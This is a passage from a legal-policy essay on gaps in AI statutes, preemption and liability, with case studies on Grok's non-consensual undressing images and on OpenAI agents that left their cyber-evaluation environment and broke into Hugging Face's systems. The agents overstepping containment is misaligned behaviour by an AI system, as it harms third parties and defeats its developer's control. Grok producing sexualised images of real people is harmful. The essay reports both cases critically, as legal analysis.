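| 3. Does other law apply? | Negligence, product liability, consumer protection | Product liability and safety, consumer and data protection |
| 4. Does anything block that law? | Probably not at present | No |
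| 5. Who can act before harm? | The state Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission | National consumer authorities, and probably product-safety authorities |

SB 53 covers the large developer that supplied the model, but the developer's safety plan has to address only catastrophic risk. The harm must come from a single incident, so the deaths of one or two drivers at a time in separate incidents are not counted together.

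In the EU, the ban on manipulation probably doesn't apply, because the app gives its bad advice openly and the start-up is not trying to deceive anyone. Article 55 binds only the provider of the underlying model, and it covers only risks specific to the most advanced capabilities, which don't include bad advice about sleep. The AI Act therefore requires the start-up to do little more than tell users they are dealing with an AI.

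The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, may fill much of the gap. It allows only safe consumer products on the market, requires manufacturers to analyse the risks before sale, and lets national authorities order dangerous products off the market. Recital 166 of the AI Act describes the regulation as a "safety net" for AI systems that are not high-risk. It is less clear whether an app sold without hardware counts as a product under the regulation, so a drafter who relies on a law like this should make sure that it covers software.

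California has no equivalent general duty to analyse an app's risks before selling it. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop the sales, but someone would first have to notice the problem.

### What a list implies about everything else

The start-up's lawyer may argue that by naming eight banned practices, and later two more, the EU showed that it accepted the rest. Lawyers call this inference *expressio unius*, from a Latin maxim meaning that to express one thing is to exclude another. In *NLRB v. SW General* (2017), Chief Justice John Roberts illustrated it with a sign at a zoo entrance that invites visitors to see the elephant, lion, hippo and giraffe. If somebody adds a notice that the giraffe is sick, visitors would reasonably assume that the other three are well.

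The inference works because whoever wrote the notice presumably had all four animals in mind. The US Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to statutes in *Barnhart v. Peabody Coal* (2003), holding that the inference requires the named items to belong to a group or series that makes it reasonable to think lawmakers left the missing one out deliberately.

In *Chevron v. Echazabal* (2002), the Court had rejected the inference. Chevron refused to let Mario Echazabal work at a refinery because the chemicals there could worsen his liver disease. The disability discrimination statute let employers turn away workers who would endanger *others* in the workplace, and Echazabal argued that it therefore did not let them turn away a worker who would endanger only himself. The Court disagreed because Congress had introduced danger to others as an example, with the words "may include", and nothing suggested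 that Congress had considered threats to the worker himself and decided to leave them out.

A drafter can introduce the list of banned uses with "including" to weaken the inference that unlisted uses are permitted. Courts may also reject that inference if the use did not exist when lawmakers wrote the list, or if accepting the inference would defeat the statute's purpose.

A court should readily accept that a practice missing from Article 5 does not breach Article 5, because the list is closed and the fines are heavy. But it should not infer from this that the practice is lawful, because Article 5(8) leaves other EU prohibitions in place. Recital 45 says these include prohibitions in areas such as data protection, non-discrimination, consumer protection and competition law.

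However, Article 5(8) mentions only *Union* law. If France banned sleep-coaching apps, the start-up could apply the exclusion inference to the savings clause and argue that the EU had preserved its own prohibitions but not those of its member states. Whether that argument works depends on how far the AI Act displaces national law.

### Negligence and product liability

The negligence rule in California's Civil Code dates from 1872. Since January 2026, the Code has also barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defense that the system caused the harm autonomously.

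Product liability doesn't depend on carelessness in the same way. The claimant normally has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. In the United States, AI companies have disputed whether software is a product. Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, was an early test of that question. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to the company's chatbots.

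In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of the claims go ahead, including negligence, product liability and a claim under the state's consumer-protection law. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. Garcia settled with Character.AI and its co-defendant Google in January 2026, before a jury decided whether the app had caused her son's death.

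Causation is also central to a California case against OpenAI. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied that it had caused his death, argued that he had misused the product, and said that ChatGPT had repeatedly directed him to seek help.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI, and applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Companies must compensate people for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. But the directive does not cover discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial loss by themselves.

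Claimants still have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive makes the proof easier. A court must presume a defect if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. A breach of the AI Act's safety rules can therefore help an injured person win her case, but a claimant hurt by an unlisted use may have no such breach to rely on. If the technology makes a defect or a causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume it once the claimant has shown that it is likely.

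### Why injured people can lose even when the harm is real

Suppose 100,000 people use the sleep app for a year. Without it, 50 of them would have had a serious crash, but 80 do. The app has apparently caused 30 crashes. Yet if nothing distinguishes one driver from another, the chance that it caused any particular crash is

30 ÷ 80 = 37.5%

An American claimant normally has to show a more than 50% chance that her version is true. On these figures all 80 drivers would lose, and the start-up would pay nothing for the 30 crashes it caused. With 101 crashes, the chance would be just over 50%, and all 101 drivers might win, including the 50 who would have crashed anyway.

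Real claimants usually have other evidence, such as messages or sleep records, and courts don't always accept bare statistics. But the example shows why a regulator is in a better position than a claimant. She needs to show only that the app makes crashes more common. A trial with volunteers in a driving simulator can show that before anyone is hurt.

Other harms never reach a court because each person loses too little to sue, or never finds out that an AI system was involved. Someone who fears future harm can sometimes get an injunction, but she has to know about the danger and persuade a judge that it threatens her in particular.

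### Consumer law before harm

Consumer protection is the most useful background duty for acting early, because public authorities can enforce it without an injured claimant. Under American federal law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a practice as unfair if it causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh.

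The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, in December 2023, although no federal statute listed facial recognition in shops as a forbidden use. The company's facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, and the FTC alleged that Rite Aid had failed to take reasonable measures to prevent this. The settlement banned the company from using the technology for security purposes for five years. The FTC had the power to act earlier, but by the time it did, staff had been following and accusing innocent customers for years.

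The FTC also generally can't fine a company for a first unfair practice unless it has broken a specific rule or an earlier order. State laws can be tougher. California's unfair competition law covers any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice, and the Attorney General can seek an injunction and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private claimants must have lost money or property to sue.

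These laws cover a great deal, but they suit some AI harms much better than others. A model that could help someone attack a railway may not mislead or injure the model's paying customers, and the railway's passengers are not among those customers. The Attorney General would have to fit the case into another branch of law, such as public nuisance, as he did when he sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion.

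### When silence becomes a protected freedom

If a statute is silent about a practice, another legislature can still regulate it unless a higher law has taken away that legislature's power to do so. Wesley Hohfeld, an American legal theorist, distinguished privileges from immunities in *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (1913). A company has a *privilege*, which later writers usually call a liberty, to do something if it has no duty not to do it. It has an *immunity* against another party if that party lacks the power to change the company's legal position.

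A residual permission starts as a liberty, meaning that the law doesn't forbid the practice. It becomes an immunity against a state or city when a higher legislature leaves the practice unregulated and also stops the state or city from regulating it. This can happen even if the higher legislature overlooked the practice and never decided that it was acceptable.

Texas has already done this on a small scale with HB 149, which displaces any local rule "regarding the use of artificial intelligence systems", although the act itself bans only a few intentional wrongs. If bus companies in Houston told their drivers to use the sleep-coaching app, the city probably could not ban the practice as a use of AI. California's SB 53 also displaces local rules, but only those adopted since January 2025 that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco therefore could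 not require extra precautions against biological weapons, but it might still be able to require precautions against railway attacks, which fall outside the act's definition of catastrophic risk.

The same technique can apply to whole countries. A drafter can limit the damage by writing the statute so that it displaces other laws only on matters where it imposes its own duty.

### Full harmonisation in the AI Act

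Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, two legal scholars, warned in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that the Commission's proposal might reduce protection in member states that wanted to go further than the EU. The draft rested mainly on the EU's power to harmonise the rules of its internal market. It defined AI very broadly but imposed most of its requirements on a much smaller group of high-risk systems. If the Act fully harmonised everything within its scope, member states might be unable to regulate the remaining systems, for which the EU had set hardly any rules.

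Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius wrote about a draft, but the enacted text keeps the main basis for their argument. According to recital 1, the Act prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems "unless explicitly authorised by this Regulation". On a literal reading, a French ban on AI sleep coaches would need an authorisation that the Act doesn't contain.

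There are several good replies. A recital has no binding force of its own, and the EU's Court of Justice asks which matters a law has actually harmonised. If the AI Act has no rule about the health effects of sleep advice, France can argue that it has not harmonised the matter. The Act also leaves some national powers in place. Member states can adopt rules on AI that are more favourable to workers, and stricter laws on remote biometric identification. (A company could answer with the exclusion inference: if the EU had to grant these powers expressly, it presumably withheld the others.)

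The best reply is that much national law does not regulate AI as such. A general rule on dangerous health advice applies whether the adviser is an app, a book or a person, and nothing in the AI Act suggests that it displaces such rules. Member states have also legislated on AI more directly. In September 2025 Italy made it a crime to spread a deepfake without a person's consent if it unjustly harms that person. At least one government therefore thought it still had room to legislate, though the Court might not agree.

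Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius's worry therefore seems justified for national laws that add requirements before an AI system can go on sale, but much less so for general civil and criminal law. A member state that wants to stop the sleep app would be safer banning the dangerous advice than banning the AI, though it would still have to respect the EU's other rules on free movement and online services. The EU's drafters could have avoided most of the uncertainty by stating in an article that member states keep their powers over any risk for which the Act sets no requirement.

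### The FRONTIER Act and state law

The United States has no general federal AI statute that displaces state law, but members of Congress proposed several in 2026. The most developed is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It resembles SB 53 but goes further. A new Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for safety plans, and the largest developers would have to hire licensed outside assessors. The assessors would judge whether a company's precautions were good enough that its models' expected benefits outweighed their catastrophic risks.

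The commerce secretary could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. This would give the secretary a strong power to act before harm occurs, but only against risks within the bill's definition. The bill adds help with cyber weapons to California's list, so it would cover the gang that attacks hospital networks, but it still would not cover the attack on passenger trains.

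Section 9(b) would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers about disclosing how they manage catastrophic risks, getting outside audits of that work, or reporting incidents. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The word "new" is a poor choice because both laws predate the bill, and California could argue that its obligations are not new and so fall outside the clause.

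The clause would prevent states from closing a gap in the bill. The federal duty to report incidents covers stolen model weights, loss of control, certain kinds of deception, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It would not apply if terrorists used a model to plan a derailment. But section 9 covers state rules on reporting any "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", so a state could not require a report either.

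By contrast, section 9(b) would seem to leave a general duty of care in force, because a state ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk is not a rule about disclosure, audits or incident reports. On that reading, California could revive the core of SB 1047 without its audits. A developer would reply that the bill's savings clause lets states regulate deployment only if they impose no substantive obligations on developers over training or release, which implies that states lose the power to impose them. The state has the better argument, because a savings clause only matters for laws that the bill would otherwise displace. But a drafter shouldn't leave such an important question to competing inferences from two lists.

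The savings clause also protects general laws that do not target AI developers, so negligence claims over the sleep app would continue. State rules protecting children would survive too. Utah's HB 286 shows how the clause would divide a single bill. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), it would have required safety plans, incident reports within 15 days, and child-protection plans for popular chatbots. The first two fall within section 9(b), while the third would probably survive. (The bill died in Utah's Senate after the White House opposed it.)

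### One rulebook or fifty

Supporters of preemption want to spare developers from following different rules in every state. In a statement published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Peters praised the bill for offering uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork". The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions.

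State laws on frontier safety so far differ rather little, since New York rewrote its law to resemble California's. The case for uniform rules is stronger for products such as hiring software, where state laws differ more, but the FRONTIER Act mostly leaves those alone.

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a broader draft from June that would have displaced state laws on AI development for three years. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft would turn existing minimum requirements into a federal maximum, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). His group considers the FRONTIER Act an improvement, but objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. California's whistleblower protections might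 survive, since they are not among the three areas in section 9.

In November Trahan moved towards Carson's position. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that she was rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws, and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would also require disclosures and audits where AI systems help build other models with little human involvement. Her office published a summary on 19 November but not the full text.

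A federal floor would let states restrict conduct that the federal act doesn't address, provided courts could tell which laws are more protective. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would make that judgment. Suppose federal law requires annual audits but imposes no duty of care, while a state imposes a duty of care but requires no audits. Neither law is clearly more protective. Congress could avoid the comparison by letting states enforce any requirement that a developer can meet while also complying with the federal act.

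### A duty of care in exchange for state law

Two Senate proposals combined a general duty with preemption. One is a draft of nearly 300 pages that Republican Marsha Blackburn published in March 2026. It would impose a duty of care on chatbot developers and let people sue AI companies for negligence, defective products and broken warranties, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). The draft would displace some conflicting state laws, but its general savings clause preserves "generally applicable law", including the common law. Some titles, including the one on protecting minors online, expressly let states go further. Blackburn presented the draft as a single federal rulebook, but it would leave states considerable room to make and apply their own law.

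The other proposal came from talks between Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. It would have required developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and let the government block an unsafe release, subject to challenge in court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would also have overridden state AI laws. According to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026), the senators were debating whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps.

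Giving up state law in exchange for a federal duty could benefit a state that has only a transparency law, because the duty could be enforced before harm occurs. But the exchange is fair only if the federal duty covers the same risks as the state laws it overrides. A federal duty limited to catastrophic risk does not replace a state law on biased hiring software. The senators had published no text, so outsiders could not check how much state law they meant to override.

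The talks ran into trouble almost at once. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, made her concerns public on 9 September (Gold 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). The talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In November Cruz still hoped the two parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress (quoted in WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*).

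| Proposal | Main obligation | Effect on state law | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackburn draft | Duty of care and product liability | Displaces some conflicting laws; general law survives | Still a draft in June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Safety plans, audits, incident reports, emergency orders | Bars state obligations in three areas | In a House committee |
| Trahan's November revision | The same, with more reporting and audits | Displaces only weaker laws | Summary published; no full text |
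| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | Duty of care against catastrophic risk; power to block releases | Overrides state AI laws | Stalled in September; no text |
| Anthropic's draft | Testing and outside evaluation; releases blocked only with a judge's approval | Overrides certain state laws | Circulating among lawmakers in October |

AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* quotes one expert who thinks Anthropic's proposal is weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Other members of Congress want to add liability. Senator Josh Hawley plans a bill that would make companies liable for AI agents they design recklessly, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence, so a bill like his should state that ordinary negligence claims survive. Otherwise companies will argue that Congress excluded those claims.

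None of these proposals is likely to become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, when pending bills lapse. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, but they will have only 56 of 100 senators and will need Republican votes to reach the 60 that most bills require. President Trump, who has resisted regulation that might slow the industry, can veto any bill that passes. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects bills on frontier safety but considers their scope and timing uncertain.

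The president can't repeal state AI laws himself. His executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge them in court, and in July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement arguing that federal law already displaces some of them. State AI laws remain enforceable unless Congress overrides them or a court rules against them or suspends them, as happened in Colorado.

### What a breach could cost

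A drafter may know that a law applies to a company without knowing whether the company will take it seriously. Suppose a hypothetical developer has an annual turnover of 20 billion, treating dollars and euros as equal.

| Breach | Maximum fine | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|
| One violation of SB 53 | 1 million | 0.005% |
| Breach of Article 55, fined under Article 101 | 600 million | 3% |
| Breach of Article 5 | 1.4 billion | 7% |

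California would need to prove 600 separate violations to match the EU's maximum fine for violating Article 55. A company that considered only the maximum fines would be equally concerned about a certain penalty under SB 53 and a one-in-600 chance of the full penalty under Article 101. The FRONTIER Act would narrow the gap by counting each day of a violation separately. At $1 million a day, one continuing violation would reach $600 million after 600 days. Ignoring an emergency order, at $10 million a day, would reach that amount in 60 days.

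The comparison leaves out the background duties, which can carry larger penalties than the AI statute. California's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so 400 violations can bring a $1 million penalty, and a court may find far more than 400 when a company misleads the public. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under that law and the state's false advertising law for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The start-up with the sleep app has broken none of the three laws in the table, but if it sold the app to 100,000 Californians on an untested promise, the Attorney General could ask for up to $250 million.

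## Two harms that no list had named

In the winter of 2025–26, users of the social network X got its chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of people so that they appeared undressed. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into another company's systems. No AI statute's list of banned uses covered either harm when it happened, so the authorities had to work out what they could do under more general laws.

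### Undressing people with Grok

xAI, the company behind Grok, added a "spicy" mode for adult content to the chatbot's own website in August 2025. Grok also answers posts on X, where anyone could reply to a stranger's photograph and ask for a version of her in a bikini. The results were public by default. Requests of this kind multiplied in December.

AI Forensics, a European non-profit, published an early count in *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026). Between 25 December and 1 January, the group collected 50,000 posts asking Grok for images and 20,000 of the images it made on X, without filtering for any type of content. In 53% of the images, or about 10,600, people wore very little, and 81% of those people were women. About 2% of the images showed people who looked younger than 18, some of them under five, though not all were scantily dressed. Another 6% showed public figures. Users got the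 images by asking in plain words and did not have to trick the chatbot.

The researchers could not ask the people in the pictures whether they had consented. But 95% of the posts mentioning Grok were replies to somebody else's post, which makes consent unlikely in most cases.

Other estimates are larger and rougher. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a sample to estimate that Grok made about three million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, according to 444's *Mától tilos a meztelenítő AI-appok használata* (2026). That is roughly 190 a minute. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites the same group's figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

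X limited image generation to paying subscribers on 9 January. By 13–14 January, the share of images showing scantily dressed people had fallen below 10%, and on 15 January X announced further restrictions. But these changes applied to X, and Grok's own website kept producing far more explicit material. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that the magazine Wired still found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities there in June.

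### Why the AI Act did not help

None of the eight original bans in Article 5 covered these systems. The closest, on manipulation, protects people whose own behaviour a system distorts, which does not include the woman in the photograph. In March 2026 the European Commission told members of the European Parliament it had concluded that the Act did not ban such systems, even those that generate child sexual abuse material. The Irish Times' *Apps creating child abuse content not banned under existing EU law* quotes the Commission's answer.

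The Commission seems at first to have thought the law was adequate. Its November 2025 bill to amend the AI Act did not change Article 5, and the proposals for a new ban came from member states and members of the Parliament.

Article 55 seemed a more promising basis for action, but the Commission could not enforce it until August 2026. xAI had signed the safety chapter of the code of practice, which gives child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images as examples of risks to look for. AI Forensics asked the Commission's AI Office to investigate xAI on that basis.

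Even with those powers, the Commission might have struggled to show that this was a systemic risk. Under the AI Act, a systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and cheap apps had been digitally undressing people in photos since 2019. AI Forensics suggests that Grok's huge audience on X could make it a model with systemic risk whatever its computing power. That may be right, but xAI could still have argued that the apps already posed this particular risk.

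### The Digital Services Act's duty to manage risks

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, has its own general duty, which does not depend on how advanced a model is. Under Articles 34 and 35, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must identify and assess systemic risks arising from their services, and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. The Act describes these risks broadly, and they include the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence, and harm to fundamental rights, minors and public security. Platforms must assess the risks every year and before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on them.

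On 26 January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had met this duty when it added Grok to the platform. Bellissens (2026) reports in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* that X also had to produce a special risk assessment of Grok's functions. The Commission could accept commitments from X, or impose interim measures if X did not change its service enough. A breach can cost up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

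The Commission had much to question in X's record. Vergnolle studied the company's three annual risk reports and found that none assessed Grok, although AI Forensics notes that X had acknowledged generative AI in general as a significant source of risk. In one report, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" because it considered its controls adequate.

AI Forensics and Vergnolle disagree about how far the duty extends. AI Forensics thought that Grok's separate website and apps fell outside the Digital Services Act, which would let xAI move a harmful feature off X and escape the duty. Vergnolle concludes that Grok is either part of X or a system related to it, and that X had to assess it either way. A drafter can avoid this argument by making the duty cover any AI system that the platform's owner connects to the platform, wherever people use it.

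The Commission had still not decided the case on 3 December 2026, more than ten months after opening it, which is not unusual. On the same day, it issued preliminary findings that Meta had failed to manage the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules* dates those proceedings to April 2024. If the Grok case moved at that speed, X would get preliminary findings in the second half of 2028.

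By then, inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien* reports, the Commission had preliminarily found breaches of the Act in 20 cases and had fined three companies. X was one of them, but its €120 million fine concerned other matters, such as its paid blue check marks. The Commission responds to complaints about its pace by saying that its decisions have to survive in court and that it would rather secure improvements than collect fines.

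### Ofcom's investigation in Britain

Britain's Online Safety Act also requires platforms to assess and reduce risks, but the relevant duty covers only illegal content. It sets out in general terms what a company must do and relies on other laws to define which images are criminal.

Ofcom, the regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January, two weeks before the Commission did. In its October update, Ofcom said it had finished gathering evidence on how X assessed the risk, handled users' reports and decided what to remove. It was now deciding whether X had complied. If it finds reasonable grounds to think X did not comply, it must issue a provisional view and let X reply before making a final decision.

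X changed its service without a ruling after Ofcom's investigation found that users who had not proved they were adults could sometimes see pornography there. xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, has also stopped British users from generating or viewing pornography on the standalone Grok, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*.

### A duty of care inside a list of bans

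The EU's institutions agreed on the new bans on 7 May 2026, a date recorded in the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026), and the bans have applied since 2 December. One covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without her explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material. In both cases, a provider may not put the system on the market if:

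- making such material is the system's intended purpose, or
- such material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome without significant technical changes, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse

A website that advertises undressing falls under the first limb, which is an ordinary item on a closed list. Grok is a general-purpose chatbot, so it would fall under the second limb, which is effectively a duty of care.

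| Question in a negligence case | Test in the second limb |
|---|---|
| Could the company have foreseen the harm? | The output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible |
| Did it take reasonable precautions? | Its safeguards are reasonable and adequate |
| What precautions were available? | Safeguards have to match the state of the art |
| Did it act on warnings? | It corrects misuse that it observes or that others report |
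| Did its carelessness cause damage? | Not required |

The last row is the main difference. An authority can act before the system has hurt anyone, and Article 5's heavy fines apply.

The preamble to the European Union's bans suggests precautions such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. It leaves the choice to the provider, since what is reasonable depends on the system and how it is distributed. The law firm William Fry infers in its briefing *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) that a company which only forbids misuse in its terms of service would struggle to show that its safeguards are adequate.

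Article 5 requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the output, while the preamble accepts measures that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. Suppose an image generator blocks 99.9% of a million attempts to undress someone. It has greatly reduced the likelihood but still made 1,000 illegal images. The Commission published draft guidelines on the bans on the day they took effect and will take comments until 8 January 2027. The final version should say which reading applies.

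The version that Parliament adopted in March would have exempted systems with effective safety measures, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The final text instead makes inadequate safeguards part of what the law forbids, so the authority will presumably have to prove that they were inadequate. With either approach, the drafter should state who has to prove whether the safeguards were adequate.

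The ban on intimate images may also miss much of what caused the scandal. It covers genitals, exposed buttocks, exposed female breasts and sexual activity, and the preamble excludes partly nude pictures that show none of these. Article 5 therefore does not ban an ordinary bikini picture, even if Grok made it from a stranger's photograph to humiliate her. AI Forensics had warned in January that laws limited to explicit images would leave out such pictures and images edited to remove a Muslim woman's hijab. The Digital Services Act's duty can cover both, because it extends to gender-based violence and fundamental rights without specifying what an image must show.

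### The first days of the ban

On the morning the ban took effect, nine of the ten most visited nudification websites were still available in Germany and Italy. In *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, an investigation with Benjamin Shultz, Mantzarlis (2026) reports that the sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. The investigators uploaded a realistic AI-generated picture of a nonexistent person to ten sites. None refused it because of its content, eight began undressing it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free.

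One morning is too soon to judge a ban, and the test cannot prove a breach by itself because the law protects only identifiable people. The sites mostly ask users to tick a box confirming that they have consent. Under the preamble, that is not enough for a system intended for intimate images, and the provider must have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted. To check this, a regulator needs either full access to how the site handles uploads or, as Mantzarlis suggests, real photographs donated by volunteers for testing.

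A small site risks a smaller fine than X does. The maximum for small and medium-sized companies is €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is lower, so a site that earns €2 million a year risks at most €140,000. The AI Act places no obligations on people who use such a site for purely personal purposes, so a teenager who makes a fake nude image of a classmate falls under national criminal law instead.

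On the same day, the Commission used the general duty to support the list by asking Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they assess and reduce the risk of spreading these apps, according to its *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. This combination is sensible because a small offshore site may ignore a regulator, but it loses customers if app stores and search engines drop it. The ban also makes it much harder for those companies to claim that the app is legitimate.

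### Whether the duty was too slow or the list too late

The Grok affair offers plenty of support to people who distrust general duties. X's duty under the Digital Services Act began in August 2023, but X never assessed Grok in the reports it filed, and the Commission opened its investigation only after the images had spread. Nearly a year after the scandal began, neither the Commission nor Ofcom had announced a decision on whether X broke the law.

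The EU's duty also misses much of the trade in sexual deepfakes. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 46 women and four men to deepfake pornography, though only eight women appeared in manipulated images that were still online. They point out that most of this harm occurs on small sites, while the strongest duties bind only the largest platforms. A ban on the tools applies to providers of any size.

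But the general duty was also the part of EU digital law that the Commission could use at once. On 8 January, three days after AI Forensics published its first analysis, the Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents on Grok, and it opened the investigation less than three weeks later. Nobody could use the list until 2 December, because lawmakers first had to pass a law extending it, which they did only after a scandal.

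The dates suggest that the general duty covered more than the lists did, but they do not show that it worked. Most of the fall in sexualised images on X came before the Commission opened its investigation. By then X had faced terrible publicity, Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok, and French authorities and Ofcom had begun investigating. The company may also have feared the Digital Services Act, but the timing does not show how much each pressure contributed.

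Vergnolle doubts that adding new provisions is better than vigorously enforcing the existing ones. She is probably right about X, because the Commission already had a duty it could enforce, and the new ban will also require it to collect evidence and prove its case. Her argument is weaker for the small sites. The duties of the largest platforms never applied to them, so Europe did need a new rule or a wider duty.

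### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating for cybersecurity skills left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face.

Criminal law has listed breaking into computers as an offence for decades. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 punishes people who access a computer without authorisation, but its main hacking offences apply only when they do so intentionally. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a federal appeal court upheld the conviction of Robert Tappan Morris, a student whose program had spread across the early internet and crashed many more machines than he expected. The court held that prosecutors had to prove that he intended the unauthorised access, but not that he intended the damage.

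OpenAI's position is different, because it wanted its agents to attack test targets, and there is no sign that anyone there wanted them to enter Hugging Face. A company can be guilty of a crime through its employees, but an AI agent is not an employee. A prosecutor would therefore need evidence that a person at OpenAI meant the agents to get in. The statute does not cover careless containment, which seems the more natural complaint.

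SB 53 names cyberattacks by a model, but only those that reach its threshold of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. OpenAI may not have had to report the intrusion to California unless the agents had deceived the company in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Incident reports under the act are confidential, so the public cannot check whether OpenAI filed one.

That left two older and more general laws, unfair competition and public nuisance, on which California's Attorney General based his November lawsuit. Public nuisance covers unreasonable interference with the health, comfort or property of a large number of people, whatever the cause. The unfair competition law lets the Attorney General sue over breaches of other statutes, so he could still make an argument based on SB 53 or computer-crime law. A court will have to decide whether either law applies to an escaped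 AI agent.

An official of the Federal Trade Commission confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. But Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the breach, so the inquiry is weak evidence that the agency was responding to it. In the Senate, Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the breach itself (Axios, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*, 2026). A senator can press a company for documents and testimony but cannot fine it, and Hawley's plan for a bill on recklessly designed agents suggests that he finds the present law inadequate. The European Commission relied on Article 55 to question OpenAI, despite the dispute about whether the article's duty covers a model still in testing.

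### Drawing conclusions from two cases

A single case can establish a point about coverage. The Grok affair shows that lawmakers can leave a well-known use off a closed list, and that another law can still apply to it. The intrusion shows that a statute can describe the right kind of conduct but still not apply to a case because its threshold for harm is too high.

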